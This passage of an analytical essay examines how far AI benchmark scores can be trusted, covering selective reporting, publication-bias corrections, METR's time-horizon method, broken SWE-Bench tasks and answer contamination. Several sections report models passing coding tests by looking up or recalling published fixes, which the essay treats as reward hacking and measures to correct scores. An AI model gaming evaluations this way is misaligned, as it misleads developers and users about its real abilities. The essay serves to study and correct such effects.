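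A more basic problem with using the 0.12 as a measure of selective reporting is that Ho and colleagues classified benchmarks, not individual scores. If Anthropic publicises a benchmark because Claude does well on it, the benchmark counts as publicised for Google's and OpenAI's models too, even if those companies left it out of their own announcements. Averaging over all the models then dilutes or cancels Claude's advantage. Much of the data also came from Epoch AI's own tests and other outside sources, so the comparison includes many scores that no developer chose to announce.

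The analysis also could not detect an advantage that every model shares, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores. If all models gained equally from training for the publicised tests, the equation would fit just as well with lower difficulty estimates for those tests and unchanged capability estimates. A real advantage on publicised tests could also have an innocent cause, because developers may publicise tests of the skills they worked hardest to improve.

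To measure selective reporting, researchers would have to compare the scores each developer announced with the scores it left out. Ho and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference, because they found that a developer's models can do better than predicted on some benchmarks and worse on others. Claude models beat the equation's predictions on SWE-bench Verified but fell short on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

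### A model of publication bias

Medical researchers face the file-drawer problem when they combine published studies in a meta-analysis. In *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) ask how strongly publication would have to favour good results to overturn the conclusion, whereas Rosenthal counted hidden studies. They call a result affirmative if it is positive and statistically significant, and assume that affirmative results are $\eta$ times as likely to be published as other results.

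The correction is inverse-probability weighting again: if good results are three times as likely to appear, each published bad result counts three times. Writing $y_i$ for a result and $w_i$ for its usual weight (one over its squared standard error), the corrected average is

$$\hat\mu_\eta = \frac{\sum_{\text{affirmative}} w_i y_i + \eta \sum_{\text{other}} w_i y_i}{\sum_{\text{affirmative}} w_i + \eta \sum_{\text{other}} w_i}.$$

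Applied to benchmarks, the simplest version replaces "affirmative" with "our model beat the rival". Suppose a developer publishes 20 comparisons, with 16 wins by an average of 5 points and 4 losses by an average of 3, all equally precise:

| How many times as readily wins are published ($\eta$) | Corrected share of wins | Corrected average lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | +3.4 |
| 2 | 67% | +2.3 |
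| 4 | 50% | +1.0 |
| 6.7 | 38% | 0 |
| 10 | 29% | −0.7 |

At $\eta = 4$, the 4 losses count as 16 and match the 16 wins. The average lead stays positive until $\eta$ reaches 6.7, because the wins had larger margins than the losses. If the developer published every win, $\eta = 4$ means it hid 12 losses. If it published only half of its wins, $\eta = 4$ means it hid 16 wins and 28 losses.

Once random error is included, a smaller bias could explain the record. If the 20 comparisons are independent, the 95% interval for the published share of wins runs from 56% to 94%. An $\eta$ of only 1.3 is then enough for the corrected interval to include a 50% share of wins.

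Nobody has measured $\eta$ for AI developers, but values of 4 or more occur elsewhere. *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses* estimates that significant positive results were between 7 and 31 times as likely as others to be included in one meta-analysis on a blood protein and heart disease. In *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*, Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur (2022) reanalysed psychology studies of interactions between people of different races and estimated that non-significant results were 19% as likely to be published as significant positive ones, an $\eta$ of about 5. A company that controls its own announcements could be more selective than a scientific field with many independent authors, or less selective if customers expect certain benchmarks. Either way, selective reporting remains an important concern even with a 16–4 record.

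Maier and colleagues estimated that figure from the published results alone, by looking for more significant results than a smooth distribution of true effects would produce. An analyst could try the same with benchmarks by collecting many announcements and comparing how often narrow wins and narrow losses appear. If the two would be about equally common without selective reporting, four times as many narrow wins would suggest an $\eta$ of 4. The method needs many results, and one developer's announcement rarely contains enough.

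In another family of models, named after the statistician John Copas, a study's chance of publication can rise with its precision and also depend on its result. *Copas-Heckman-Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare-Event Meta-Analysis* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to rare events. These models seem less suited to benchmarks, since a developer has little reason to publish a score just because the test had more questions.

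In the worst case of the Mathur–VanderWeele model, $\eta$ is unlimited and only the non-affirmative results count. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) applies this case to 99 trials that compared conventional needles for spinal taps with atraumatic ones, which have a blunter tip. Atraumatic needles cut the risk of headache by 50% across all the trials and by 29% across the 68 non-affirmative ones, so no amount of this kind of bias could explain away the benefit. The apparent benefit of a group of cancer drugs disappeared under the same analysis.

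A benchmark record can pass this test only if the analyst keeps the original definition of "non-affirmative", which includes small leads that are not significant. The non-affirmative trials include many such small benefits, so their average can still be positive. If the analyst counts only losses to the rival as non-affirmative, the worst case is a loss by definition, and the test is less informative.

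The model assumes that, within each group, the size of a win or loss doesn't affect whether it is published, but a developer would probably rather publish a narrow loss than a heavy one. If the 12 hidden losses in the example averaged 8 points instead of 3, the true average would be a deficit of 0.9 points instead of a lead of 1.0. The method also needs some published losses to reweight, so it can't correct an announcement that contains only wins, where the suspicion of selection is strongest.

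### What a full list of evaluations would settle

If a developer listed every evaluation it ran, with scores, readers could calculate $\eta$ by counting. If the full record behind the 16–4 announcement was 18 wins and 6 losses, the developer published 89% of its wins and 67% of its losses, and $\eta$ was 1.3. If the full record was 20 wins and 20 losses, $\eta$ was 4. With the list, readers could use the full record and would not need the correction.

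Even a list without scores might be enough. If the developer ran 24 comparisons, the model would still lead 16 to 8 even if all four missing ones were losses. Under the no-assumption bounds, the model stays ahead for any total up to 31 comparisons.

Such a list would not show whether each score was accurate, although the database by Reuel and colleagues helps by marking scores that only the developer has reported. It also would not stop a developer from avoiding tests it expected to do badly on, or from leaving an informal trial run off the list. Committing to benchmarks in advance would address part of this. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in a model's chemical or biological risk. A developer that did the same for ordinary capabilities would have to name its benchmarks before it knew which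 ones its model would do well on.

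## How far results depend on which tasks are in the test

Even if a developer published all its scores, readers would still be relying on whoever chose the tasks in each benchmark. The best-documented case is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI model would succeed half the time. A 50% time horizon of 12 hours means the model has an even chance of success on tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

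Forecasters rely on this measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so its staff and outsiders have recalculated the horizons under different assumptions.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from the HCAST collection, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. None takes a person more than about 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. When METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*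 that this is the case for 29% of the tasks.

Each AI model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the task length $t$ rises:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds with probability $p$ is

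$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which imply a slope of about 0.6. Its curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The longest tasks in the suite are well short of the length at which the model would almost always fail, so few data constrain the curve at long task lengths.

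METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated tasks. It calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap:

1. Draw families at random from the suite, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Redraw the tasks within each family, and then the attempts at each task.
3. Refit the curve and record the horizon.
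4. Repeat many times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Soon after joining METR, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

Running the model more times on the same tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty in the result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but this happens 83% of the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, so the result depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

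### METR's review of its own assumptions

In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Alexander Barry of METR then examined what other choices could change:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | Also inside the published intervals |
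| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Small |
| Random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, possibly 0–60% | Perhaps 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |

The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. Models sometimes fail these tasks, and the failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry showed this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

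Barry also tried eleven other curves, and tested most of the methods by leaving out one family at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. This kind of test can show which curve better predicts results on the suite's tasks, but it provides little evidence about task lengths at which the suite has few tasks.

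Nguyen and Fithian fitted curves that let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes people. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Using these curves instead mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincide.

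### Public and private tasks

Prompts or solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks (about 15%), including all five RE-Bench tasks. When Barry dropped the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved.

Leaked answers could explain this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate and that Opus 4.6 got them because it is particularly good at this type of optimisation problem.

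ISED's proposal to publish a random half of a benchmark would make such a gap easier to interpret. METR's public tasks are not a random selection, so removing them changes the mix of skills tested as well as the opportunity for leaks. Whether the gap comes from leaks or from the change in skills, a handful of tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the headline figure.

### Correcting for errors in human times

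Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors are random, but they still raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because the longest recorded lengths tend to be too high. A model that solves a "20-hour" task may really have solved a 10-hour one.

Nobody can remove the errors from the data, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. The measurement-error method SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", does this in four steps:

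1. **Estimate the existing noise.** Barry compared different people's times on the same task, and expert estimates with measured times. On the scale of natural logarithms, the standard deviation was 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for an expert estimate.
2. **Add noise.** Barry multiplied the task lengths by random factors whose variance was $\lambda$ times the existing noise, created 200 altered datasets for each value of $\lambda$, and recalculated the horizon in each. The very short tasks kept their original lengths.
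3. **Fit the trend.** The ratio of the new horizon to the original one follows $e^{b\lambda}$, where $b$ measures how fast added noise raises the horizon.
4. **Extrapolate backwards.** Setting $\lambda = -1$ removes the original noise, so the corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by $e^{-b}$.

For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the uncorrected one. Equivalently, doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 57% on the fitted trend. In individual simulations the rise ranged from zero to 150%, so the correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. SIMEX also assumes that the trend continues below $\lambda = 0$, where no simulation is possible.

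With the noise correction and private tasks only, the standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. Barry notes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside the published confidence intervals. This estimate is almost exactly at the lower limit of 5.3 hours, and two of the other curves give estimates just below it. But the published interval covers only random error, and an interval centred on 5 hours 20 minutes would extend well below 5.3 hours.

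Some errors in human times have the opposite effect. METR ignores failed human attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is still evidence that the task may take longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that including these attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, which could offset much of Barry's noise correction. In the same analysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

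The doubling time, which is how long the leading models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every recorded task length is twice the true one, every horizon is also double its true value and the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with task length is more serious. A horizon that grows from 10 minutes to 12 hours has doubled 6.2 times, but if the "12-hour" tasks really take 6 hours, it has doubled only 5.2 times, and the doubling time is about a fifth longer. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. A related possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

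### Sampling uncertainty and representativeness

The bootstrap estimates how much the horizon would change if METR drew another set of tasks from a population like its suite. It doesn't measure how closely that population resembles real work, because it only resamples the 79 task families in the suite and can't add types of task that METR left out.

Suppose Opus 4.6 does have a 12-hour horizon on tasks like METR's, and that half of real software work is messier. Say a messy task is as hard for the model as a tidy one that takes four times as long. The model's horizon is then 3 hours on messy work and 6 hours on the full mix. Doubling the number of tidy task families would narrow the interval by roughly 30%, but it would still be centred on 12 hours. The factor of four is a bias parameter, and it can't be estimated from the suite's results alone.

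METR did not draw its tasks at random from a list of real work, so it can't reweight them to match such a list. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind the time horizon, wrote in a January 2026 post for METR that its staff, like most benchmark developers, mostly build tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years. He acknowledges that this could cause selection bias. Leaving out easy tasks lowers current results, but picking tasks that models seem likely to manage soon could make later progress look faster.

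METR also needs tasks that a program can grade, which probably makes models look better than they are at ordinary work. Developers train models extensively on such problems, so the test resembles the training. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would essentially have to build more realistic training problems than the AI companies do.

The tasks are also self-contained, so neither people nor models need to know an existing codebase or consult colleagues. None involves back-and-forth with a person. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

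METR's own studies suggest that these differences matter. Its 2025 paper found that models did worse on messier tasks, and a later study found that they did substantially worse when graders judged their output as a whole than when it was checked automatically. A comparison across fields found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It also found exponential growth in the other fields, so the growth trend may apply more generally than any particular horizon length.

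Human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty in some settings. Kwa cites OpenAI's finding that on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it. The price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa does not know why it failed to predict success. Nguyen and Fithian cite similarly weak relationships for video tasks and for a broad range of paid work. The overall relationship is strong on METR's software suite, but their analysis assumes that the suite represents real tasks.

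### Criticisms from outside

One complaint is that too few long tasks determine the results. In December 2025 the blogger shash42 pointed out, in *How to game the METR plot*, that the original suite had only six tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could train a model for such contests and raise the model's horizon without making it much better at other software work. METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a developer would know what to train for.

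METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped, but models improved faster than the suite grew. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Adding long tasks to a test suite is difficult. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post calling for a larger suite, says that collecting even the incomplete human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years. It predicts that tasks will become exponentially harder to build as they get longer, and also less valid, because most jobs that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. Adding long tasks could therefore reduce a suite's random error but increase its bias.

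Other critics dispute the trend. Jonas Moss argued in February 2026 that METR's data cannot distinguish between different growth trajectories. In response to questions about alternative trends, METR says that exponential growth fits models released between 2019 and March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. This is a good defence of exponential growth as a description of those years, but it is little help in choosing which curve to extend into the future. Kwa accepts that there is little data on how much growth will speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about this speed-up can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

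### The November 2026 update

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, an update published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier suite's limit was 16 hours. The new task lengths are partly estimates, so the errors that Barry studied remain a concern.

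Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also includes work that requires judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain hard to establish on tasks without a clear way to check the results.

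OpenAI reported a similar gap in November, with its models doing worse on tasks its employees had assigned at work than on METR's original suite. Newsroom America describes the suite's tasks as both easier and more verifiable, so difficulty may explain some of the gap.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR figures are reconstructions from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, not METR's own measurements, and the companies may define success or human time differently. Still, a factor of 33 is much larger than anything in Barry's review. If the definitions are even roughly comparable, most of the gap must come from the tasks.

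Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work met the standard it expects of employees, although two of them lead its capability index. That standard is stricter than completing half of the tasks, so the result cannot be converted into a time horizon. But it shows that a model can lead an index of benchmarks without doing a particular organisation's work to the standard that organisation expects.

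### What would settle the question

To find out how well METR's suite represents real software work, researchers would need a random sample of tasks from that work, with each task's length recorded before any model attempted it. They would then run the same models on these tasks, eliciting their abilities as carefully as on METR's suite. Reviewers who did not know whether a person or a model had produced each result would judge whether it was usable.

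The hypothetical model with a horizon of 12 hours on tidy tasks and 3 hours on messy ones would succeed on about 30% of messy tasks that take a person 12 hours, compared with 50% of tidy tasks of that length. With 100 such messy tasks, the 95% interval would run from 21% to 39%, which excludes 50%. With the slope of 0.6, that interval corresponds to a horizon of about 1.3 to 5.7 hours. The estimate would be imprecise, but good enough to show that the tidy suite overstated the model's performance on messy tasks.

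The human work alone would take 1,200 hours if people had to do every task from scratch. A company could save most of that time by sampling finished jobs with reliable time records, as long as the model could not see the solutions. OpenAI and Google already have data on their own internal work. If they published how they selected the tasks, how long people took and what counted as success, METR could run the same models on its own suite and compare success rates on tasks of equal length.

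## How faulty tasks and leaked answers change a coding score

A task can closely resemble real work and still give the wrong result, either because its automatic tests reject a correct fix or because the answer had already leaked to the model. OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks for these problems and published enough figures for outsiders to run a bias analysis.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

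SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests written for the original fix to decide whether a model's repair passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

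In about 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description left out.

OpenAI also found signs of leaked solutions. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

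To remove the flawed tasks from a score, an analyst needs to know how many of them the model passed:

$$\text{success rate on sound tasks} = \frac{\text{passes} - \text{passes on broken tasks}}{\text{all tasks} - \text{broken tasks}}.$$

Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Its success rate on the sound tasks is (400 − 31)/(500 − 82) = 88%, higher than its raw score of 80% because it failed most of the flawed tasks. But a model that remembered 31 fixes probably remembered some for sound tasks too, so the 88% may be too high.

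The calculation also assumes that the other 362 tasks are sound. The audit excluded them because o3 solved them consistently. Their tests are therefore unlikely to reject most reasonable fixes, but they might accept bad ones. Auditing the tasks a model fails is a better way to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak. The published count is consistent with anything from 82 to 444 flawed tasks in total. Epoch AI had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low", which could still be true of the 362.

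### More passes than sound tasks

OpenAI's February post recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken.

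The highest pass rate at the time was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 587 − 531 = 56 broken tasks. The score on sound tasks is lowest if the model passed all 200 broken tasks, and highest if it passed every sound task and only 56 broken ones:

| Who judged the tasks | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest broken tasks passed | Success rate on sound tasks |
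|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 | 73% to 100% |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 | 70% to 100% |

The raw score of 80.3% lies inside both ranges, so the audit alone does not show whether it is too high or too low. The raw score understates the model's success on sound tasks if the model passed fewer than about 161 of the 200 broken tasks, and overstates it if the model passed more.

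### Where the extra passes could come from

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests barely check the requested feature. OpenAI's agents put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, and its engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks) there. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' counts, or at least 36 by the engineers', and those passes still need an explanation. Most of the other broken tasks have faults that should make a correct solution fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test required two.

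A reviewer may call a hard but possible task broken when a good programmer could still guess what the test wants, for example by following naming habits elsewhere in the code. OpenAI's agents had access to the code so that they could rule out such cases, but their judgments and the engineers' overlapped only 74% of the time. Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, had engineers check 200 tasks that its automated audits had flagged, and the engineers rejected the complaint for 45 of them.

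The bugs are old, so their fixes are public, and a model with internet access can sometimes find the fix during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports an experiment at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. When lookups were blocked, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

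Those figures explain much of the increase in passes. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks with lookups and 534 without. If 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 106 of them with lookups, but may have passed as few as 3 without. If 249 are broken, the minimums are 155 with lookups and 52 without. Weak tests alone could account for the minimum without lookups, since the agents counted 30 of them and the engineers counted 69.

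Cursor's auditing program classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. Subtracting all of these, about 55 points of the 87.1% score, would be wrong because blocking lookups lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could evidently solve most of these tasks without help. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. An unnamed frontier model had copied the public fix on 351 tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked access to the site.

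The size of the effect differs greatly between models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked at tasks that several models from the same developer had all passed. They confirmed improper passes on 24% of the tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, and found none for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under different conditions, so the comparison is only descriptive. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5 still had a rate of 67%. Little of the drop between the two Fable models is therefore explained by tasks that left the count because Fable 5.1 stopped looking up the answer and failed.

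An analyst therefore cannot subtract Opus 4.8's 14 points from another model's score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested GPT-5.4 with known routes to the answers blocked. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold, 3 points below the 57.7% OpenAI reported. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in a plain scaffold, above the 53.4% Anthropic reported. Retrieving answers probably had little effect on the scores those developers reported.

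Blocking lookups does not stop a model from recalling fixes it saw in training. OpenAI's February post says such cases were much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and that no model it tested could reproduce a complete fix word for word. This evidence makes memory a weaker explanation than retrieval for the extra passes, but does not rule it out.

### The tasks nobody reviewed

The 70% to 100% range is calculated as if all 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter did not flag were sound. If a fifth of them were also broken, the number of broken tasks would rise from 200 to 289. The model would then have passed at least 145 broken tasks, and the bottom of the range would fall to 67%. OpenAI's figures don't show how many of the 445 are broken, because OpenAI reviewed only the tasks its filter had flagged.

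Scale AI's later repair of the benchmark gives some reason for doubt. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks in several rounds and repaired or discarded 480. Their last round of automated audits had flagged only 200 tasks, but in a final review they edited 340 of the other 531. Most of those edits changed only grading files, and some were precautions. In 94 tasks, however, the reviewers added a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions had not stated. If all 94 counted as broken, about 18% of the unflagged tasks would have been broken.

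A random sample avoids the problem. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. An LLM judge, which also makes mistakes, then decided which fixes worked. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong fixes 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

It is unclear what the 24% and 8.5% are percentages of. If the tests reject 24% of correct fixes, even a perfect model would score only 76%. A score of 80.3% would then be impossible, and an analyst correcting it would have to discard these values. If both figures are shares of all attempts, the tests wrongly failed 24% of attempts and wrongly passed 8.5%, so the models' average success rate was 15.5 points higher than recorded. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only 30 tasks.

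### How much a leak adds to a score

The simplest way to isolate contamination is to compare a model's results on old questions with its results on new questions of equal difficulty. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems in the style of the widely used GSM8K. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems for some model families and barely changed for others.

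More recent studies leak questions on purpose, so the researchers know how much contamination there is. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six benchmarks, each repeated three times. The leak raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, reached 61.2%, so a high score alone does not indicate a leak.

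Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how accurately models with known leaks answered original and reworded questions. When the test had leaked, models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such gap. Across 47 public models, the ranking on the original questions had a correlation of 0.997 with the ranking on reworded questions and 0.972 with the ranking on newly written ones. Those models, which include Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, are old by current standards. The similar rankings also don't show that the scores were right, since a leak that helps every model equally leaves the order unchanged.

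Comparing a model's accuracy on original and reworded questions misses much of the effect of a leak. When Opoku and Banahene leaked questions to four models, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. The comparison detects only the 6-point difference, about a quarter of the leak's effect. If such an audit concluded that the original wording raised a model's score by at most 5 points, the total effect of a leak could still be around 20 points.

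Opoku and Banahene also set out a bias analysis for such comparisons. The gap between the original and the reworded questions has two parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of exposure} + \text{difference in difficulty}.$$

They estimate the difference in difficulty from private questions that no model can have seen, and assume that this estimate is within $\rho$ of the true difference for the public benchmark. For example, if a model scores 8 points higher on the original wording of public questions than on the reworded versions, and 3 points higher on the first wording of private questions, the estimated effect of exposure is 5 points. Sampling error aside, the conclusion that exposure helped holds as long as $\rho$ is below 5. In their audit of five open models on two benchmarks, they found no advantage consistent with exposure, but the interval for some combinations of model and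 benchmark extended up to 21 points.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering and rewriting parts of the code, and rewording the bug reports, without changing how the programs behaved. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models. A fourth model's rate fell by 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks that the researchers picked because they showed the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming had the largest effect.

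The disguise might lower scores simply by making the tasks harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 bug reports newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence because the sample is small. The same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would be only about five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The drop on SWE-bench Verified could also reflect familiarity with popular projects rather than knowledge of the answers, since an engineer who had used a project for years would find the disguised version harder too.

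Some benchmarks show no sign that leaked answers affect scores. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level mathematical proofs, compared 88 problems that had solutions online with 126 that did not, and found no significant difference for any of five models. A partly memorized solution is probably less useful there than on a short-answer test, because the model has to write out a complete proof.

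Leakage may be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported in November that contamination had worsened sharply within a month. It counts a test question as leaked only if the model can reproduce the question, any accompanying material and the answer. That is good evidence that the model saw the question, but it does not show how many points the model gained from the leak.

### Putting the biases together

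Opus 4.8 is the best case for a combined analysis of SWE-Bench Pro because Cursor's experiment has already removed most of the retrieval. Blocking lookups reduced the model's passes by 103, and at least 106 of its passes in the open test must have been on broken tasks. Many passes are probably in both groups, so an analyst who started from the open test's 637 passes and subtracted both numbers would remove those passes twice.

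The analysis starts from the 534 passes in the restricted test and uses the agents' count of 200 broken tasks:

1. Assume that the model passed all 30 tasks with weak tests, and subtract them.
2. Let $g$ be the share of the other 170 broken tasks that it passed, by guessing what the test wanted or by remembering the fix. Subtract $170g$.
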